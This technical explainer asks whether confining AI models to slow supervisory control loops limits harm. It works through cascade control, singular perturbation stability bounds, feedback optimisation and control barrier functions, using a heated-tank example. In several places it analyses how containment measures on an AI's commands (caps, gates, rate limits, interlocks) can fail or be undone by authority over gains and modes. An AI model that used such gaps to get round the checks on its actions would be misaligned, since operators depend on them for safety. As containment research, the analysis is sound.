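# Timescale Separation as a Containment Strategy for Learned Components: Does Keeping AI in Slow Control Loops Limit Harm?

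## What does it mean to keep AI in the slow loop?

Timescale separation is a control engineering principle in which one part of a system acts quickly and settles before a slower part changes its instructions. Most large plants and machines already work this way. A fast, simple controller holds a temperature, pressure or motor speed at a target, while a slower operator, optimisation program or, more recently, AI model sets the target. Many engineers who want to use neural networks or language models in physical systems propose to give them only the slower role. They hope that if a model can only change targets every few minutes, and the controller below it never changes, the model can do only limited harm. Containment here means an upper limit on the harm a component can cause, whatever it commands within its permissions.

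### Feedback and settling time

Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as the active use of a system's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay near their desired values. A feedback loop does this in a repeating cycle. A sensor measures the output. A controller compares the measurement with the desired value, called the setpoint, and computes a correction from the difference. An actuator, such as a valve, heater or motor, then applies the correction.

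A heated tank of liquid, for example, might need to stay at 60 °C. Cold liquid runs in, warm liquid runs out, and a fixed temperature controller adjusts the heater. If the inflow turns colder, the measured temperature drops and the controller raises the heater power until the temperature recovers. An AI model sits above this controller. It is the system's learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training. Every five minutes it reads the plant's data and writes a new setpoint of up to 95 °C. The tank has a hard limit of 100 °C. Process engineers call the five-degree gap a backoff. It leaves room for the temperature to overshoot the setpoint without crossing the limit.

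How quickly the tank follows a new setpoint depends on the time constant of its control loop, here 10 seconds. For the simplest kind of response, the temperature $y$ after time $t$ is

$$y(t) = y_0 + (y_s - y_0)\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $y_0$ is the starting temperature, $y_s$ the setpoint and $\tau$ the time constant. After one time constant the tank has covered 63.2% of the distance, and after four 98.2%. So if the AI raises the setpoint from 60 to 70 °C, the tank reaches 66.3 °C in 10 seconds and 69.8 °C in 40. By the time the AI writes again, 30 time constants have passed and no thermometer could find the remaining error.

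### Why the inner loop has to be faster

Engineers used nested control loops long before anyone considered putting AI in one. In cascade control, the outer controller sets the setpoint of an inner controller instead of moving a valve or heater itself. *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an outer loop regulates airflow by choosing a fan speed and an inner loop drives the motor to hold that speed. The design makes the inner loop at least five times faster than the outer one.

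The outer loop has to be slower because it is designed as if the inner loop responded instantly. If the inner loop lags too much, the outer controller commands more fan speed, measures too little airflow because the fan is still accelerating, and commands even more. The airflow overshoots, the outer controller reverses, and the two loops end up working against each other. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the outer loop's time constant should be at least 4 times the inner loop's, and preferably 10 times. At a ratio of 3 or less, the loops start to interact and resonate. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a range of 3 to 10, so the recommended minimum varies slightly.

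The 4 has a short derivation. If each loop taken alone has a first-order response, with time constants $\tau_1$ (outer) and $\tau_2$ (inner), the behaviour of the pair depends on the roots of

$$\tau_1\tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0.$$

The roots are real, and the response does not oscillate, exactly when $\tau_1/\tau_2 \ge 4$. In this idealised model, which omits the delays present in real loops, a smaller ratio causes oscillation but not instability. The preferred ratio of 10 leaves a margin for drift, because an inner loop can slow down and reduce the separation as equipment ages or conditions change.

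Mathematicians usually invert this ratio and write it as the separation parameter $\varepsilon = \tau_2/\tau_1$, so a smaller value means better separation. The rule of thumb then becomes an $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.25. In the tank, if the AI's five-minute interval is the slow timescale, $\varepsilon$ is 10/300, or about 0.03, which makes the AI very slow by the ordinary standards of process control.

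### The usual three layers

Large systems have more than two control loops. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a three-layer pattern that recurs in aircraft, robots, power grids and human movement. The top layer makes decisions, such as which location a robot should visit next, and runs slowest. The middle layer plans a trajectory to carry out each decision. The bottom layer, feedback control, keeps the machine on that trajectory and corrects for bumps and gusts. On robots, it typically runs 1,000 times a second or faster. In a power grid, the three layers are economic dispatch (deciding how much each generator produces), secondary frequency control and primary frequency control.

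This division came largely from computing time and had little to do with distrust of the upper layers. Rosolia, Singletary and Ames (2020), in *Unified Multi-Rate Control*, built all three layers for a Segway-like robot that falls over without constant correction. Their planner took 12 milliseconds on average to compute its command, and at most about 30, so it could not have run 1,000 times a second. They ran it 20 times a second. The feedback controller took less than a millisecond. When they tested a planner alone for comparison, the robot drifted out of its permitted error band, both in simulation and on the real machine. *Multi-Rate Control Design Leveraging Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control Policies* (2020), which put planners running at 2 and 10 cycles a second above a controller running at 1,000, also found that limits were violated when the fast layer was removed.

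Industrial plants have the same structure, but on much longer timescales. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes it for chemical production, and *Combination of Site-Wide and Real-Time Optimization* (2024) describes it for sites that make hydrogen with several electrolysers.

| System | Slowest layer | Middle layer | Fast loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway-like robot (Rosolia and colleagues) | New destination when the robot reaches the last one | 20 times a second | 1,000 times a second in simulation, 800 on hardware |
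| Chemical plant (*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*) | Economic setpoints every few hours or days | Supervisory controller that carries out those setpoints | Within seconds |
| Electrolyser site (*Combination of Site-Wide and Real-Time Optimization*) | Plan covering hours to days | Setpoints at intervals of minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Heated tank | AI, every five minutes | None | 10-second time constant |

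"Slow" is relative to the system being controlled. Twenty decisions a second is slow for a balancing robot but would be very fast for a refinery. *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) separates the timescales of its real-time layer and the layer above by one or two orders of magnitude, and that gap matters more than the absolute speed of either layer.

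A good fast loop lets the layers above it use a simpler model of the machine. For example, because the fast loop keeps a four-legged robot upright, a planner can treat the robot as a wheeled cart. Matni and colleagues point out that this simplification breaks down when the planned path exceeds what the fast loop can track. They also report an experiment in which a four-legged robot had to place its feet on stepping stones. With the foot-placement constraint in both the planning layer and the fast layer, the robot took 140 steps without a miss. There were 5 failures with the constraint only in the fast layer and 6 with it only in the planning layer. The fast loop therefore did not make up for a planner that lacked the constraint.

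*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) is a good current example of an AI in the slow loop. It uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant that is unstable without control. Conventional controllers adjust the plant's valves every 36 seconds. A language model above them runs when an alarm sounds or at a check every two hours, but at most once every 15 minutes, and proposes one action each time. Alhazmi notes that placing a language model directly inside a fast feedback loop gives no guarantee of stability, and considers the slow position far more practical.

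### Four claims inside one

The claim that this position contains an AI is really four claims:

- The AI cannot destabilise the fast loop.
- Its authority, the range of things it may change, has a bound.
- There is time to check its commands.
- The plant survives if the AI stops.

They rest on different parts of the design, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

Timescale separation bears most directly on stability. If the controller is fixed and the tank settles between commands, the tank approaches each new setpoint smoothly, and the AI and the controller don't work against each other as two badly matched loops do. Stating the exact conditions takes some mathematics. Even where they hold, stability guarantees little, because a controller would settle at a setpoint of 105 °C just as smoothly as at 60 °C.

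The 95 °C cap keeps the AI from commanding 105 °C, and it would do so even if the AI wrote a setpoint every second, so this limit on the AI's authority doesn't depend on the loop being slow. Rosolia and colleagues' safety theorem for their robot explicitly assumes a similar limit, that the decision layer only picks destinations inside the free space. A designer who writes the decision layer by hand can check that assumption, but if the layer is learned, something else has to enforce it. This is usually a gate, a fixed check that admits or blocks each command before it takes effect.

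A long interval between commands gives time to check a command only if the system holds it back until the check is complete. Otherwise, even with five minutes between commands, each one can take effect before anyone reviews it. If the AI moves the setpoint from 60 to 95 °C, and the heater has the power to follow, the tank passes 82 °C after 10 seconds and 94 °C after 40. An operator who opens the log a minute later is too late to prevent the change. Alhazmi's design holds commands back. For a setpoint change, a simulator first runs the plant forward six hours with the proposed action and six hours without it, then blocks the action if it would cause or hasten a shutdown, or would leave too little margin on pressure or temperature. The model can revise a blocked action once, and if the revision also fails, the system does nothing.

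An AI that stops altogether also does nothing, and whether that is harmless depends on the moment. The tank's controller keeps holding the last setpoint. An outage may pass unnoticed if that was 60 °C, but if it was 95 °C, the tank stays five degrees below its limit until someone intervenes. The outage may also interrupt other tasks of the slow layer. Skogestad includes among these keeping the actuators away from saturation, the state in which a heater or valve is at its physical limit and can correct no further. A heater already at full power, for instance, cannot compensate for a colder inflow. This is one reason plants have interlocks, independent mechanisms that shut the process down when a variable crosses a hard limit. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, they trip at a reactor temperature of 175 °C, whatever the language model is doing.

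### Setpoints, gains and modes

So far the AI has written only setpoints. This is the mildest of three kinds of authority because it changes the controller's target but not how the controller responds. The tank's time constant stays at 10 seconds whether the target is 60 or 95 °C, at least while the heater stays below full power and the tank behaves much the same across that range.

Gains are the numbers that determine how strongly a controller reacts to an error, and an AI that can rewrite them can change the fast loop itself. In the simple loops that Skogestad analyses, settling time varies inversely with gain. An AI that cut the tank controller's gain to an eighth would stretch the time constant from 10 seconds to 80, and the timescale ratio would fall from 30 to 3.75, below the recommended minimum. An AI with authority over gains can therefore undo the timescale separation. Too high a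 gain is also dangerous, because any delay in the sensor or the heater can turn corrections into growing swings. The risk is smaller when a language model proposes gains before the plant runs, as in several studies that Alhazmi cites, because engineers can test them first.

Modes determine which controller, loop or procedure is in charge. One mode command could switch the tank's controller from automatic to manual and freeze the heater at its current power, leaving no fast loop and therefore no timescale separation. Switching causes trouble even between controllers that each work well. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, warns that for certain parameter values and noisy measurements a switching scheme can chatter, meaning it flips rapidly back and forth, or even behave chaotically. Alhazmi gives the language model some authority over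 modes by letting it turn on control loops that engineers have built in advance, but each loop then stays on for the rest of the run.

Alhazmi rules out direct commands to the valves entirely. An AI with that power would bypass the fast loop, however seldom it acted.

### How often and how much

Keeping a component in a slow loop limits how often it acts, but not how much each action can change. The tank's AI gets twelve commands an hour, and any one of them can move the target by 35 degrees. A component that wrote a new setpoint every second would act 300 times as often, but if each write could move the target by only a hundredth of a degree, it could shift the target by at most 3 degrees in five minutes.

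Alhazmi's rules separately limit which setpoints the language model can choose and how often it can change them. Each setpoint must lie within fixed bounds, and each change must stay under a maximum step size. The model must also wait a minimum time between changes and can make at most twelve decisions in 48 hours. With only these timing limits, it could send the plant any setpoint, up to twelve times in that period.

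## What does the mathematics of two timescales guarantee?

Singular perturbation theory, the mathematics of systems with a fast and a slow part, gives conditions under which a slow AI cannot destabilise the fast loop. Its main result is that the combined system is stable if the separation parameter ε stays below a threshold ε\*. But ε\* exists only if the slow part would be stable with a fast loop that followed its commands perfectly, which is hard to establish for a learned component.

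### Splitting one system into two

The theory describes a system with two speeds by a pair of equations:

$$\dot x = f(x,z), \qquad \varepsilon \dot z = g(x,z).$$

Here $x$ stands for the slow quantities and $z$ for the fast ones. A small ε makes $z$ fast because $z$ changes at the rate $g/\varepsilon$. In the heated tank, let $z$ be the temperature and $x$ the setpoint, both measured as deviations from the desired 60 °C. With five minutes as the unit of time, ε is again about 0.03, and the temperature follows $\varepsilon\dot z = x - z$. Suppose for now that a simple rule, instead of an AI, lowers the setpoint at a rate proportional to the excess temperature, so $\dot x = -z$.

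If the fast loop settled instantly, $g(x,z)$ would always be zero. Solving $g(x,z)=0$ for $z$ gives the settled value, $z = h(x)$. For the tank, $h(x) = x$, because the temperature ends up at the setpoint. Putting this value into the slow equation gives the reduced system:

$$\dot x = f(x, h(x)).$$

For the tank this is $\dot x = -x$, so any deviation dies away.

The boundary-layer system describes how the fast part settles. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2024), in *On Fixed-Time Stability for a Class of Singularly Perturbed Systems*, derive it by measuring the fast variable from its moving target, $q = z - h(x)$, and using a faster clock, $\sigma = t/\varepsilon$. The chain rule then gives

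$$\frac{dq}{d\sigma} = g(x,\, q + h(x)) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\, f(x,\, q+h(x)).$$

The last term is the motion of the target while the fast loop chases it. Setting ε to zero removes that term and freezes $x$, which leaves

$$\frac{dq}{d\sigma} = g(x,\, q + h(x)).$$

For the tank this is $dq/d\sigma = -q$, the ordinary exponential approach to a fixed setpoint.

### Tikhonov's theorem

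*Online Feedback Optimization and Singular Perturbation via Contraction Theory* (Cothren, Bullo and Dall'Anese, 2023) traces the theory to early work by Tikhonov, Levinson and Vasileva. It credits Kokotović and Sannuti with bringing the theory into control engineering in the late 1960s.

Tikhonov's theorem gives conditions under which the reduced system approximates the full one. If $h(x)$ is a stable resting point of the boundary-layer system for every $x$ the system passes through, and $z$ starts close enough to be drawn towards it, then over any fixed stretch of time the solution of the full system approaches that of the reduced system as ε goes to zero, except for a brief period at the start when $z$ has not yet reached $h(x)$. The condition on where $z$ starts matters because $g(x,z)=0$ can have several solutions. Some chemical reactors, for example, can settle at either of two temperatures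 under the same cooling.

The theorem doesn't require the reduced system to be stable. Suppose someone gets a sign wrong in the tank's rule, so that it raises the setpoint when the tank is too hot ($\dot x = +z$). The fast loop still settles at every setpoint, but the reduced system is now $\dot x = x$, which grows without limit, and the full system grows with it. The full system's growth rate is the positive root of $\varepsilon s^2 + s - 1 = 0$, which is 0.97 per five minutes at the tank's separation. As ε shrinks, this rate approaches the reduced system's rate of 1, so greater separation makes the tank follow the bad rule more closely.

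Cothren and colleagues explain that, for a guarantee that lasts indefinitely, the standard results also require the reduced system and the boundary-layer system to have exponentially stable resting points, and ε to be small enough.

### How small is small enough?

Saberi's doctoral thesis, *Stability and Control of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (1983), supervised by Hassan Khalil, gave an explicit answer. The journal version is Saberi and Khalil (1984), *Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems*. The method uses Lyapunov functions, which resemble energy. Such a function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take, so a system that has one must come to rest.

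Take one such function $V(x)$ for the reduced system and another, $W(x,q)$, for the boundary-layer system. Let $\psi(x)$ and $\phi(q)$ measure how far each part is from rest. The theorem needs four inequalities:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} f(x,h(x)) \le -\alpha_1 \psi^2$$

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial q}\, g(x,q+h(x)) \le -\alpha_2 \phi^2$$

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\big[f(x,q+h(x)) - f(x,h(x))\big] \le \beta_1 \psi\phi$$

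$$\Big[\frac{\partial W}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial W}{\partial q}\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\Big] f(x,q+h(x)) \le \beta_2 \psi\phi + \gamma \phi^2$$

The first two conditions require each part to be stable alone. The other two limit how much the parts disturb each other, which is necessary because two stable parts can form an unstable whole. Tang and colleagues make the same point about a stricter property, reaching rest within a fixed time from any starting point.

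For the tank with its correct rule, $V = x^2/2$ and $W = q^2/2$ satisfy all four, and every constant equals 1.

| Constant | Meaning | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | How strongly the slow part returns to rest if the fast loop is always settled | 1 |
| α₂ | How strongly the fast loop settles if the slow part stands still | 1 |
| β₁ | How much an unsettled fast loop disturbs the slow part | 1 |
| β₂ | How much the slow part's own deviation from rest disturbs the fast loop | 1 |
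| γ | How much the fast loop's error comes back to it through the slow part | 1 |

The next step is to add the two functions with a weight $d$ between 0 and 1, as $(1-d)V + dW$. This sum falls along every path of the full system if

$$d(1-d)\,\alpha_1\Big(\frac{\alpha_2}{\varepsilon} - \gamma\Big) > \tfrac14\big[(1-d)\beta_1 + d\beta_2\big]^2 .$$

A small enough ε makes the left side as large as necessary. The weight that tolerates the largest ε is $d = \beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$, and it gives

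$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\alpha_1\alpha_2}{\alpha_1\gamma + \beta_1\beta_2}.$$

The system is stable for every ε below ε\*. Stronger damping in either part raises this limit, and stronger coupling between the parts lowers it. In one of Saberi's examples, making the slow variables' effect on the fast ones 100 times stronger cut ε\* by a factor of 100.

For the tank, ε\* is 1/2. But the tank's two equations combine into $\varepsilon s^2 + s + 1 = 0$, whose roots are stable for every positive ε. So although the theorem guarantees stability below the bound, a system that exceeds it may still be stable. Saberi notes that above ε\*, either the system is unstable or the criterion has failed to detect its stability.

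### Which assumptions does a learned component put in doubt?

The guarantee depends on all of the following:

- For every permitted setpoint, the fast loop has a steady state that varies smoothly with the setpoint.
- The fast loop settles there, with the same minimum strength α₂ at every setpoint.
- The reduced system is stable, with α₁ above zero.
- The slow part follows a fixed rule $f$, smooth enough for β₁, β₂ and γ to be finite.
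- The slow variables move continuously.
- ε is below ε\*, and the system starts inside the region where the inequalities hold.

The steady-state and settling conditions concern only the fixed controller, so an engineer can test them with the AI disconnected by stepping the setpoint through its range. The conditions can fail if the heater saturates or if the AI is allowed to change gains or modes.

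The stability of the reduced system depends on the AI. The constant α₁ measures how reliably the AI's decisions would bring a plant that followed them perfectly back to rest. In ordinary control design, an engineer chooses $f$ and can calculate α₁ from it. For a learned component, training produces $f$ but doesn't provide a value for α₁. If no positive α₁ exists, there is no ε\* either, and slowing the AI further won't create one, as the tank with the wrong sign shows.

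For a small neural network with a few inputs, an engineer can sometimes find a Lyapunov function after training. For a language model, even defining $x$ is hard, because it has to include everything the model carries from one decision to the next, such as its notes and the history in its prompt. If the model samples its answers at random or the supplier updates it, $f$ isn't fixed.

It is also doubtful that a language model responds smoothly. Finite values of β₁, β₂ and γ mean, roughly, that a small change in a reading produces a proportionally small change in the command, but the model could treat 69.9 °C as normal and 70.1 °C as an emergency.

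The AI writes a new setpoint every five minutes rather than moving it continuously, and the fast loop has to settle again after each jump. This doesn't harm the fast loop if the interval is long enough, but it makes the slow part a sequence of separate decisions, so a differential equation is the wrong way to describe it.

Even without an AI, the constants can be hard to find. Cothren and colleagues note that Lyapunov methods often show only that some limit on ε exists, or express it in Lyapunov-function parameters that engineers can't easily identify. They instead use contraction, the property that any two paths of a system approach each other at a guaranteed rate. This gives limits on ε in terms of quantities that are easier to estimate, such as how steeply the equations change with each variable. It also bounds how far the real system strays from the reduced one when disturbances keep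 changing. But both the fast part and the reduced system must be contracting, so a learned slow component still has to meet a stability condition of its own.

All of this concerns stability alone. A stable tank can still cross its temperature limit on the way to rest.

### When slowing down works

Real plants usually have more than one lag. Suppose that the tank takes time to warm up and that its thermometer sits in a thick metal sleeve that also takes time to warm up. Each has a time constant $T$. Above them, a slow integrator moves the setpoint at a rate equal to $k$ times the measured error. Together they give

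$$s(Ts+1)^2 + k = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad T^2s^3 + 2Ts^2 + s + k = 0.$$

A standard test for cubic equations, the Routh criterion, shows that all the roots are stable exactly when $2T > T^2k$, which means

$$0 < k < \frac{2}{T}.$$

With $T$ = 10 seconds, $k$ must stay below 0.2 per second, so for an error of 1 K the integrator must move the setpoint by less than 0.2 K each second.

At that limit the temperature oscillates forever, with a period of about 63 seconds. At that period, each lag delays the signal by an eighth of a cycle and the integrator delays it by a quarter, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the wrong direction. The two lags together halve the swing and the integrator doubles it, so the swing stays the same size, whereas a larger $k$ would make it grow.

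Slowing the integrator does fix the instability here, because neither it nor the plant is faulty and any small enough $k$ makes the pair stable. The separation parameter is $kT$, the ratio of the lag to the integrator's time constant, and its true limit is 2. The composite-Lyapunov formula gives a much stricter limit. With plain sums of squares for $V$ and $W$, ε\* is about 0.19, which certifies only values of $k$ below 0.019 per second.

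### When waiting makes no difference

Now let an AI make separate decisions, and let it be as patient as anyone could ask. It adjusts the tank's setpoint to correct the temperature of the product further down the line, where each degree of setpoint eventually changes the product by one degree. It waits until everything has settled, reads the error $e_n$, and moves the setpoint by $K$ times that error in the opposite direction. Once the plant has settled again, the new error is

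$$e_{n+1} = e_n - K e_n = (1-K)\,e_n .$$

If $K$ is 1, the error disappears in one step. Any $K$ between 0 and 2 shrinks the error. With $K = 2.2$, each decision multiplies the error by −1.2, so the product swings between too hot and too cold, further each time. An error of 1 kelvin grows to about 6.2 kelvin after ten decisions and would reach 38 kelvin after twenty if nothing else stopped it.

The waiting time between decisions does not appear in the formula, so the error reaches 6.2 K after ten decisions whether they take 50 minutes, at one every five minutes, or ten days, at one a day. Waiting longer doesn't make the sequence of decisions stable, but it does delay the error, which may be valuable if someone is watching.

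An ordinary mistake could produce such a $K$. An AI trained on a plant whose product responded less than half as strongly to the setpoint would overcorrect by about this much. If it had learned the wrong direction, $K$ would be negative and every decision would enlarge the error.

A check designed for continuous controllers could also miss the problem. A correction of 2.2 times the error, spread over 300 seconds, averages 0.0073 per second. That is about 1/27 of the 0.2 limit for the plant with two lags, and below even the cautious limit of 0.019. But the average doesn't reflect that the AI makes its whole correction at once, before it measures any of the result.

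Slowing the AI down therefore prevents instability caused by the two loops interfering with each other, but not instability in the decision rule itself. For this AI, the reduced system is the sequence $e_{n+1} = (1-K)e_n$, and the theorem requires that sequence to be stable before separation can help.

### Optimisers that steer a live plant

Engineers have studied one case in which the slow component is a full algorithm, called feedback-based optimisation. Ordinary gradient descent finds the lowest point of a cost function by repeatedly stepping downhill. In feedback-based optimisation, each step changes the real plant's inputs, and the optimiser measures the plant's outputs live instead of using a model to predict where they will settle. Power grids are the most common application.

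Menta, Hauswirth and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of Dynamic Feedback Optimization with Applications to Power Systems*, worked out how fast such an optimiser may run on a stable linear plant. Its gain $k$, which sets how quickly it moves downhill, must satisfy

$$k < \frac{1}{2\ell\beta}.$$

The constant ℓ measures how sharply the cost's slope changes with the plant's state. The constant β is larger for plants that respond more slowly or more strongly to their inputs. The integrator above is the simplest optimiser of this kind, because it performs gradient descent on half the squared error. For the plant with two lags, ℓ is 1 and β is $1.25\,T$, so the bound allows $k$ up to 0.04 per second, which is twice the limit from the general formula and a fifth of the true limit.

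Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, extended the result to nonlinear plants and to more algorithms. For plain gradient descent their condition is

$$k < \frac{c}{\zeta L},$$

where $c$ is the strength with which the plant settles, ζ is how much a change of input unsettles it, and $L$ is how much an unsettled plant distorts the optimiser's estimate of the slope. The proof adds a plant function and an optimiser function with a weight, as Saberi's does, and the condition is again damping divided by coupling. The same limit holds when hard bounds restrict the inputs, provided the optimiser respects those bounds as it moves.

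Other algorithms have different bounds on their gain. For an optimiser with momentum, which builds up speed as it goes downhill, the square of the gain divided by the damping must be below $c/(\zeta L)$. Saddle-point methods can keep the plant's outputs within limits once it has settled, but the outputs may violate those limits before then. The general bound that covers such methods has an extra factor that makes it stricter. For plain gradient descent, it allows at most half the gain that the bound specific to gradient descent allows.

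Hauswirth and colleagues simulated two random plants, each with 20 states and 5 inputs, to find out how cautious their limit on the gain is. At the limit, the first plant reached its optimum about as quickly as the reduced system did, and it became unstable only above 10 times the limit. The second was still stable at 200 times the limit but converged much more slowly, and it became unstable above 290 times. A plant that converges more slowly as the gain rises may therefore be close to instability.

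They found two popular algorithms unsuitable for this use:

- **Subgradient descent** handles cost functions with sharp corners, such as the absolute value of an error. At a corner the slope jumps from −1 to +1, so the controller flips between pushing fully one way and fully the other. The plant never settles at the optimum.
- **Accelerated gradient descent**, a continuous form of Nesterov's method, gains speed by reducing its damping over time. However large the damping is at first, it eventually falls below what the plant needs, and the loop becomes unstable.

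Both algorithms converge in the reduced system, where the plant settles instantly, so an algorithm can pass every offline test and still fail on the live plant. The accelerated method could also pass a short live test, because it becomes unstable only later. These published algorithms are a few lines long, and experts could see from the equations which assumption each one broke. A learned component has no comparable equation to inspect, and it may also respond abruptly or change its behaviour over time.

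### Replacing slowness with a model

A slow optimiser reacts late to disturbances, so researchers have looked for ways to run it faster. *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation* (Bianchi and Dörfler, 2024) gives a condition under which the optimiser is stable at any gain. Roughly, the plant and the optimiser must each damp their own deviations more strongly than they disturb each other. A pure integrator fails this condition because it has no damping of its own. A designer can add damping by penalising large inputs in the cost function, but the plant then settles somewhat away from the true optimum.

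*Sensitivity-conditioning* (2023) instead adds a feed-forward term to the fast part, so that it adjusts to the slow part's movement in advance rather than after a lag.

More recent work changes the optimiser's input. Simpson-Porco (2026), in *Dynamic Performance Considerations in Feedback-Based Optimization and Applications in Power Systems*, traces the speed limit to a single substitution, in which the optimiser uses the current measurement in place of the settled value. This is wrong while the plant is still moving. Yousefi and Simpson-Porco (2025), in *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators*, correct the error with a model that runs alongside the plant. This estimator uses the inputs and measurements to work out the plant's present state and any unmeasured disturbance. It then calculates where the outputs would settle if nothing changed, and the optimiser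 uses this corrected value.

For a stable linear plant with a constant disturbance and an exact model, they proved that the system is stable at any optimiser speed, because the estimator's error no longer depends on the optimiser. The error affects the optimiser and the optimiser affects the plant, but there is no influence in the other direction. A one-way chain of stable parts of this kind is stable. Its speed depends on its slowest part, so with a fast estimator and optimiser the whole system converges as quickly as the plant can.

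In a follow-up, *Performance Enhancement of Primal-Dual Feedback-Based Optimization using Estimators*, Yousefi and Simpson-Porco (2026) simulated a power grid that suddenly had to supply an extra 40 megawatts. The ordinary optimiser was unstable with a time constant of 18. With a time constant of 500 it was stable, but the grid frequency dipped further and recovered slowly. With the estimator, the optimiser was stable with a time constant of 1.

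Using the estimator makes the design depend much more on the model. The ordinary method requires only a measure of how far each output eventually moves when an input changes. Some sufficiently slow setting then works for any stable linear plant, even if the engineer knows little about how the plant behaves before it settles. The estimator also requires the plant's full dynamics, the way disturbances enter it, and sensors that can distinguish a disturbance from the plant's own motion. If a heat exchanger fouls or a valve starts to stick, the model no longer matches the plant. The optimiser's actions then create errors in the estimate, and those errors affect the optimiser in turn, which restores the feedback path that the proof had removed. The theorem doesn't specify how much model error the design can tolerate.

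A partial model brings back part of the speed limit. Yousefi and Simpson-Porco also analysed an estimator that models only the plant's slower dynamics. The optimiser's time constant must then exceed

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^*-\varepsilon},$$

where ε now describes how fast the unmodelled part of the plant is, and $c$ and ε\* are constants that depend on the plant and the design. If the unmodelled part is very fast, the optimiser can be fast too. As ε approaches ε\*, the required time constant grows without limit, and beyond ε\* the theorem guarantees no speed at all. They leave estimators that depend less on an explicit plant model to future work.

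These results also assume that the slow part is an optimiser whose stability follows from a known, well-behaved cost function. An estimator would not stabilise the AI with $K$ = 2.2, because that AI already waits for settled values and the estimator would only supply them sooner. If the AI then decided every 10 seconds, its error would reach 6.2 K in 100 seconds instead of 50 minutes.

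## When does a stable system also stay within its safety limits?

A stable system stays within its safety limits if the fast loop's error has a known maximum and every slow command leaves at least that much margin. Stability alone guarantees neither condition. It means only that the tank eventually settles at its setpoint, and the tank may overheat before then.

### A permitted setpoint that breaks the limit

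So far the tank has approached each new setpoint without overshooting, because its loop had a first-order response. Many real temperature loops overshoot, for example because the controller keeps heating while a slow thermometer catches up. Suppose the tank's loop overshoots by 20% of each step. It is still stable and still settles well before the AI's next command.

The AI then moves the setpoint from 60 to 95 °C, which its cap allows. This 35-degree step produces a 7-degree overshoot, so the tank peaks at 102 °C, two degrees above its hard limit. Limiting the AI to fewer commands per hour would not lower this peak, which depends only on the size of the step.

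With 20% overshoot, the five-degree backoff is enough for steps of up to 25 degrees. The highest safe setpoint is 93.3 °C if the tank starts at 60 °C, but only 86.7 °C if it starts at 20 °C. A fixed cap on the setpoint therefore doesn't limit the temperature to the same value.

### Control barrier functions

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) relates the gap between stability and safety to a distinction that Leslie Lamport introduced in computer science in 1977. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, and a safety property means that something bad never does. Stability is a liveness property. The matching safety property is forward invariance, which means that every path that starts inside a given set of states stays inside it.

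To work with such a set, engineers describe it by a function $B(x)$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the tank's temperature $y$, this could be $B = 100 - y$. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, for a set with a smooth edge, the set is forward invariant exactly when $B$ is not decreasing at any point on the edge. That condition gives a controller no warning before it reaches the edge, so the modern version applies everywhere inside:

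$$\dot B \ge -aB.$$

A function $B$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, some available input satisfies this inequality. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. With $a$ = 0.1 per second, the tank may heat by at most 1 degree per second at 90 °C and 0.1 degrees per second at 99 °C. Under this rule, $B$ never falls below $B(0)e^{-at}$, so it never reaches zero. The general definition replaces $aB$ with any increasing function of $B$ that is zero at zero.

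A safety filter uses the inequality to correct another controller's commands. If a command satisfies the inequality, the filter lets it through, and otherwise it substitutes the closest command that does. The controller can be of any kind, including a neural network. But the filter needs a good model of how commands affect the plant. The plant must also be able to carry out the correction, so the filter cannot make a tank cool faster if the heater is already off.

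### When the fast loop lags behind a safe command

Designers often write the filter for the reduced system, in which the fast loop tracks its commands instantly. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues did this for robots in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (2021). Their filter chooses a safe velocity from the robot's position alone, and an ordinary controller then tracks that velocity. They proved that the robot stays safe if its velocity error decays at a rate λ greater than $a$ and it starts far enough from any obstacle to allow for its initial velocity error.

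In a simulation with two obstacles and a tracking gain of 1 per second, the robot stayed safe with $a$ = 0.1 and 0.2 but not with 0.5 or 1. The failure at 0.5 may look surprising, since 0.5 is less than 1. But this simple controller removes the velocity error at a rate of 1 per second only if the safe velocity stays constant, and near an obstacle it keeps changing. For a robot heading straight at a wall, with tracking gain $c$ and the filter active, the distance $D$ to the wall follows

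$$\ddot D + c\,\dot D + c\,a\,D = 0.$$

The robot approaches without oscillating only if $c/a$ is at least 4, so $a$ can be at most 0.25. The rule for cascade control has the same factor of 4. A ratio below 4 only made those loops oscillate, but it makes the robot hit the wall on its first swing.

### Extending a slow certificate to the full system

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, prove a more general result, the safety counterpart of the ε\* theorem for stability. It covers only limits on the slow state. The tank's temperature is the fast state, so the result does not apply to its 100 °C limit.

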